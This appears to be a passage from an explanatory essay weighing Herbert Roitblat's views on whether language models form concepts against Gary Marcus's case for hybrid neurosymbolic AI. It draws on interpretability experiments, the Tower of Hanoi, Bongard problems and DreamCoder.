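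The results for addition are more mixed. Roitblat notes that anyone who follows the carrying method taught in school can add numbers of any length, whereas smaller language models got some digits of a three-digit sum right and others wrong. He suspected that larger models had simply memorized more examples. But Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two pathways at once to add 36 and 59. One estimated the total, and the other determined that the last digit was 5. The second pathway worked like a small memorized table, but the model did not recall the whole sum. It also did not carry, though it described the carrying method when asked how it had found the answer. This supports Roitblat's warning that we can't tell what method a model used from a correct answer or a plausible explanation.

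So does another detail of the Dallas experiment. A shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated alongside the two-step route. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes this kind of mixture with a formula. If *x* is the question, the probability of an answer is:

*P(answer | x) = P(steps | x) × P(answer | steps, x) + P(direct | x) × P(answer | direct, x)*

The first half covers reasoning through the intermediate fact, and the second covers direct recall. A model can answer correctly either way, and how much it relies on each can vary by question.

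Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. But a few good examples are enough to refute a claim that something never happens. The model learned its Texas features from the statistics of text, and the experiment shows that such learning can produce an internal state that represents a place and helps determine the answer.

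### Does an internal feature count as a concept?

The Texas features are more than an intervening variable in Roitblat's sense because they are activity inside the model, whereas resistance, for example, is only a ratio of measurements. The researchers labeled the features before measuring the effects of changing them. When they changed the features but kept the prompt the same, the answer changed as expected from the labels. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, calls this kind of causal test the gold standard for locating what produces a behavior.

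It is a better test than finding that internal activity merely correlates with something in the world. Researchers have extracted board positions and geographical coordinates from language models, but *World Properties without World Models* (2026) suggests that associations between words may explain such results. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) both studies errors and intervenes inside the model. Correct and incorrect arithmetic steps left measurably different patterns inside a model, and in one case amplifying a feature changed a wrong answer of −42 to the correct −41.

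But a theory-like concept has to affect more than one answer. Electrons were a good hypothesis because they explained things that nobody had used to define them. Similarly, if a model has a real concept of Texas, replacing it with California should change the model's answers about neighboring states, the coastline and the governor as well as the capital, and these answers should fit together.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a model that handles both pictures and text. The model was given a picture of the Canadian flag and a question. Altering its features for the country, with the picture and question unchanged, changed its answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". The city and the region changed together, as expected if both depend on a concept of the country. The result also fits Roitblat's requirement that concepts be separate from words,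 since the model had to get the country from a picture.

But when the researchers changed the model's country features from Denmark to Jamaica in a question about an airport code, the answer went from CPH (Copenhagen) to SIN (Singapore) instead of the correct KIN (Kingston). Replacing the model's entire internal state produced the right answer every time, so the change to the country features may have been too narrow. The model's concept of Jamaica may also be only weakly connected to its airport.

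Theory gives some reason to expect models to form concepts during training. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) assumes that hidden variables, such as topic, tense or sentiment, generate the text that a model learns from. It shows that, under this assumption, a model learning to predict the next token forms internal representations that approximately combine the probabilities of those variables. This is an answer to Roitblat's claim that such training can capture only relationships among tokens. But a variable that records the topic of a sentence is much simpler than a theory of that topic. A theory of zoos, for example, would include why people visit them and what would happen if the animals escaped.

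The evidence is weakest on whether language models can reason about causes and revise their concepts. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites studies in which language models failed to reason through several causal steps or to keep track of a changing situation. Swapping one state for another does not test whether a concept can change with experience. A child who finds no cotton candy at the zoo can remember that afterward. A language model can accept a correction during a conversation, but its parameters usually stay fixed after training, so the correction lasts only while it remains in the text the model is using.

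## How do his proposals compare with those of Gary Marcus and other hybrid AI advocates?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of current AI, thinks a machine needs an internal record of the world that it can update as things change. He wants to build such machines with hybrid AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Marcus and Roitblat do not seem to have debated each other, and Roitblat does not cite Marcus in his 2024 and 2025 papers, so this comparison relies on their separate writings.

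Roitblat and Marcus have different goals. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus argued for "robust" intelligence, meaning the ability to apply knowledge reliably to a wide range of problems, as an ordinary adult does. He considers this a more modest aim than general intelligence. Roitblat also wants the machine to find and frame the problems, which is not part of Marcus's definition.

### Marcus's four steps

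Marcus starts with a simple failure. Suppose someone trains a small neural network to copy binary numbers, using these examples:

*0010 → 0010, 1000 → 1000, 1010 → 1010, 0100 → 0100*

A person who then sees 1111 will answer 1111. The network typically answers 1110, because every number in its training ended in 0 and it never had a reason to produce a 1 in the last place. A computer program avoids the error by using a variable:

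*f(x) = x*

Here *x* stands for any number, so the rule covers numbers the programmer never considered. This is an example of symbol manipulation, which Marcus describes in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* as treating thinking like a kind of algebra. He believes people manipulate symbols too. In 1999 he and his colleagues found that seven-month-old infants could learn the pattern in "la ta ta" and recognize it in entirely different syllables.

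Marcus's first step is a hybrid architecture in which neural networks learn from data and symbols express general rules, because symbols alone do not explain learning.

Marcus's next step is to build a large store of knowledge, including knowledge of causes. The best-known attempt is Doug Lenat's CYC, which began in 1984 and took thousands of person-years, with disappointing results. Marcus expects machines to learn most of what they need, but he wants them to start with a framework for time, space and causality. He, Ernest Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue wrote general rules about containers, for example that two objects cannot overlap in space. A robot with enough of these rules might work out how to use an unfamiliar kettle with a hidden spout.

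The remaining steps are reasoning and "cognitive models", which keep track of particular people and things. If someone puts two books on an empty shelf and then adds another, a listener's model of the shelf goes from two books to three. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had trouble with this. After a sentence about leaving clothes at the dry cleaner's and a question about where they were, it continued "at my mom's house."

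Marcus predicted that systems without detailed internal models would "forever resemble GPT-2". Current language models easily answer the kinds of questions GPT-2 got wrong, and they have also proved famous theorems. Either the prediction was wrong or training gave these models something like the internal models Marcus wanted. He allows for the second possibility, writing that a network could manipulate symbols without its designers knowing, and that this would be a victory for symbols as well as for neural networks.

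That makes good performance a poor test of his theory. Researchers would have to look for variables and rules inside the network, and the evidence so far is mixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, added two numbers by combining an estimate with a small memorized table instead of carrying digits.

### Are coding agents hybrids?

Marcus has continued to advocate this approach. *Rethinking A.I. Part 2* (Simanaitis, 2025) summarizes a New York Times essay in which he again called for world models, core knowledge and a mix of neural and symbolic tools. In Marketplace's *large language models versus world models* (2025), he argued that people should program some of the rules of the world into the algorithms. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, called hybrids the most promising path to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning.

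In April 2026, Marcus announced that the field had taken the first of his four steps. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, whose source code had leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he points to a 3,167-line section of conventional code, with 486 branch points, at the center of the system. He also argues that symbolic AI does an important part of the work whenever a language model calls a code tool.

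Under such a broad definition, nearly every product built around a language model is a hybrid, because these products all depend on ordinary software. A more useful question is how much the symbolic part contributes. Marcus can answer it for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays worse without its search tree. But he offers no comparison of Claude Code with and without its conventional code, so he has not shown that being a hybrid makes it better.

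He presented stronger evidence soon afterward. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, describes an experiment at Tufts University with the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, you move the top *n* − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then put the others back on top of it. The smallest possible number of moves is therefore:

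*M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1*

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 7 moves with three disks and 15 with four. Someone who knows the rule can solve it at any size. Researchers at Tufts compared a hybrid that had a symbolic planner with neural models that extend language models to control robots. On a version of the puzzle with three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95 percent of the time and the best neural model 34 percent. With four blocks, which the hybrid had not seen before, it succeeded 78 percent of the time, while the neural models always failed.

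Marcus concedes that the researchers built this hybrid specifically for its task. He would prefer "a general purpose system that can induce what is needed" each time.

### Where the problem space comes from

That is close to what Roitblat found missing when he commented on hybrid AI for TechTalks in 2021. Developers had already built hybrids that needed less training data and reasoned more consistently than pure neural networks. Roitblat thought hybrids were important, but he expected them to improve only at well-structured problems, because their designers would still have to supply the problem space.

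Scientific American describes Stockfish, the best chess program, as a neural network paired with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. This hybrid is very successful, but people supplied the tree.

Roitblat had the same objection to Bengio's and LeCun's proposals. Bengio calls his proposal "System 2 deep learning", after Kahneman's term for deliberate thinking. According to TechTalks' *The case for hybrid artificial intelligence* (2020), Bengio wants networks that can combine familiar parts in new ways, handle data unlike their training data and represent causes. Marcus likes some of Bengio's methods but doubts that they will be enough without symbols. This dispute matters less to Roitblat, because the designers frame the problem either way. In LeCun's self-supervised learning, a network predicts missing parts of its data, but the designers still decide what it should predict and how to score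 its predictions.

Marcus had noticed a similar difficulty with CYC, which could draw sophisticated inferences about the plot of *Romeo and Juliet* only after engineers had translated the story into logic by hand. He wrote that very few problems come in that form, which limited CYC's commercial use. He wanted future systems to build their own models from text or video, but he acknowledged that nobody had automated this.

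A language model that writes its own code is a partial answer to Roitblat. When it writes a program to solve a new puzzle, the model chooses the variables, the permitted moves and the test for a solution. The programming language restricts these choices very little, but the user usually supplies the puzzle.

This is also why Marcus's two arguments about Claude Code have different implications for Roitblat. The conventional code that runs the agent is a human contribution, at least to the extent that people wrote it, whereas the code the agent writes during a task is the machine's own attempt to represent the problem.

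### How much should designers build in?

Marcus and Roitblat make much the same complaint about language models. In a World Science Festival interview, Marcus said that these models build "an approximation of how people use words." Roitblat told TechTalks that they were "plagiarists with a layer of abstraction." Both men want machines to represent objects and causes, but they emphasize different kinds of knowledge, and a machine would presumably need both. A cognitive model in Marcus's sense records that your clothes are at the dry cleaner's, while a theory-like concept in Roitblat's sense would explain what a dry cleaner does and why you might leave clothes there.

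Roitblat is less impressed by symbols than Marcus is. In his 2024 essay, Roitblat points out that logic carries truth from premises to a conclusion but cannot establish that the premises are true. If all men are mortal and Daneel is a man, then Daneel is mortal. But if Daneel is an immortal robot, the conclusion is false, and logic alone cannot reveal the mistake. Marcus would probably agree, since he says at least some symbols must connect to perception.

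Roitblat and Marcus differ more over innate structure. Noam Chomsky, whose criticism helped discredit Skinner's theory of language, argued that people have a built-in "language organ" and that experience adjusts its settings and supplies the words. Roitblat considers this theory as deficient as Skinner's. Marcus, by contrast, wants machines to start with substantial knowledge, although the frameworks he proposes for time, space and causality are much more general than a language organ.

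Roitblat could reject the idea of a language organ and still accept these frameworks. In his book he says evolution gave people mechanisms for recognizing faces and judging distances. But any structure designers build into a machine adds to its anthropogenic debt, so Marcus's program would increase it.

Marcus can fairly reply that every learner starts with some structure. Neural networks come with a fixed number of layers, a learning rule and a way to encode their inputs, and Roitblat lists all three in some form among the things humans contribute. One of the most useful built-in structures is convolution, which makes a network look for the same features all over an image. Bengio told Marcus in a 2019 debate that convolution was acceptable because it took only "three lines of code", but he was wary of adding much more. Marcus saw no reason to keep the amount of built-in structure small.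 The human genome specifies a good deal of the brain's initial structure, and he thinks designers should ask which starting knowledge would make the rest easiest to learn.

People get full credit for solving a problem even though evolution gave them some of the abilities they used. This suggests that Roitblat should distinguish between general knowledge and help with a particular problem. Knowing that objects continue to exist when out of sight is useful almost everywhere, and a machine that started with this knowledge could still frame its own problems. A machine given the chess tree, however, has much of its problem already framed.

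Marcus's plan is also more specific. He names the components and cites working systems, so experiments like the one at Tufts can count for or against it. Roitblat mostly describes what a machine should achieve. He comes closest to proposing a mechanism in his 2024 essay, when he discusses the mathematician Henri Poincaré. Poincaré recalled a sleepless night when ideas collided until pairs of them locked together, leading him to a discovery. Roitblat notes that there are far too many possible combinations to try at random, and suggests that "some kind of diffusion method" might select promising ones, but he does not explain how.

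Ben Goertzel, another advocate of hybrids, is more optimistic about general intelligence than either Roitblat or Marcus. His OpenCog Hyperon project combines neural networks, logic and evolving programs around a shared store of knowledge. In 2024 he said human-level AI could plausibly arrive within three to eight years. Roitblat would presumably ask who chooses such a system's goals, as he does when he objects to Goertzel's definition of intelligence.

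### A Bongard problem

Bongard problems make the differences between these approaches easier to see. In one problem, the six drawings on the left show triangles and the six on the right show quadrilaterals. The solver has to say what distinguishes the two sets.

Kharagorgiev's network only had to choose between two drawings. Also in 2018, Stefan Depeweg, Constantin Rothkopf and Frank Jäkel presented a solver that did produce a rule. Image-processing software extracted the shapes in each drawing and translated them into a symbolic vocabulary that the researchers had devised. The solver then searched for rules in that vocabulary and used Bayesian inference to compare them:

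*P(rule | drawings) ∝ P(drawings | rule) × P(rule)*

The rule "contains a shape" is true of all 12 drawings, so it cannot be the answer. "Contains a triangle" is true only of those on the left. "Contains a large triangle" would also work if all six triangles happened to be large, but someone who wanted to communicate that rule would probably have put some small triangles on the right. The solver accounted for this sort of reasoning and solved more of Bongard's problems than any earlier system, though far from all of them.

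| | Kharagorgiev's network | Depeweg and colleagues' solver | What Roitblat wants the machine to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Learned from a million images made from 24 units that he chose | Described in a vocabulary that the researchers devised | Find the relevant features itself |
| Possible answers | One of two drawings | Any rule the vocabulary can express | Work out what kinds of answer are possible |
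| Framing | A choice between pictures | A search for the most probable rule | Decide how to approach the puzzle |

A puzzle might show two pieces that would fit together in each drawing on the left, and two that would not in each drawing on the right. A vocabulary limited to shapes, sizes and positions cannot express this difference simply. Roitblat would want the machine to identify fitting together as a property worth considering.

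A current language model that accepts images does not have such a limited vocabulary. It can process all 12 drawings and answer in ordinary English, so nobody has to turn the puzzle into a multiple-choice question. But Bongard's problems and their solutions have been online for years, and a model may have learned the answers in training. Roitblat notes that people can keep making new problems, which would be a fairer test.

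Advocates of hybrids can also point to systems that extend their own vocabulary. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues developed, solves problems by writing short programs. It then turns parts that several of its programs share into new, reusable operations. It also trains a neural network to predict which operations will help with a new problem.

A little arithmetic shows why this is useful. Suppose a system has 10 basic operations and needs a program that is 12 operations long. If it has also learned one new operation that shortens the program to four, the number of candidates falls dramatically:

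*10¹² = 1,000,000,000,000*

*11⁴ = 14,641*

Roitblat could object that the new operation only combines old ones, so the system is still searching a space that people defined. But the chess tree also combined existing ideas, since players knew the legal moves and mathematicians knew about trees. If the chess tree counts as a new representation, some of DreamCoder's operations should too. The stronger objection is that DreamCoder's designers chose its problems and the rule for deciding which operations to keep, so it develops new vocabulary only to serve goals that people set.
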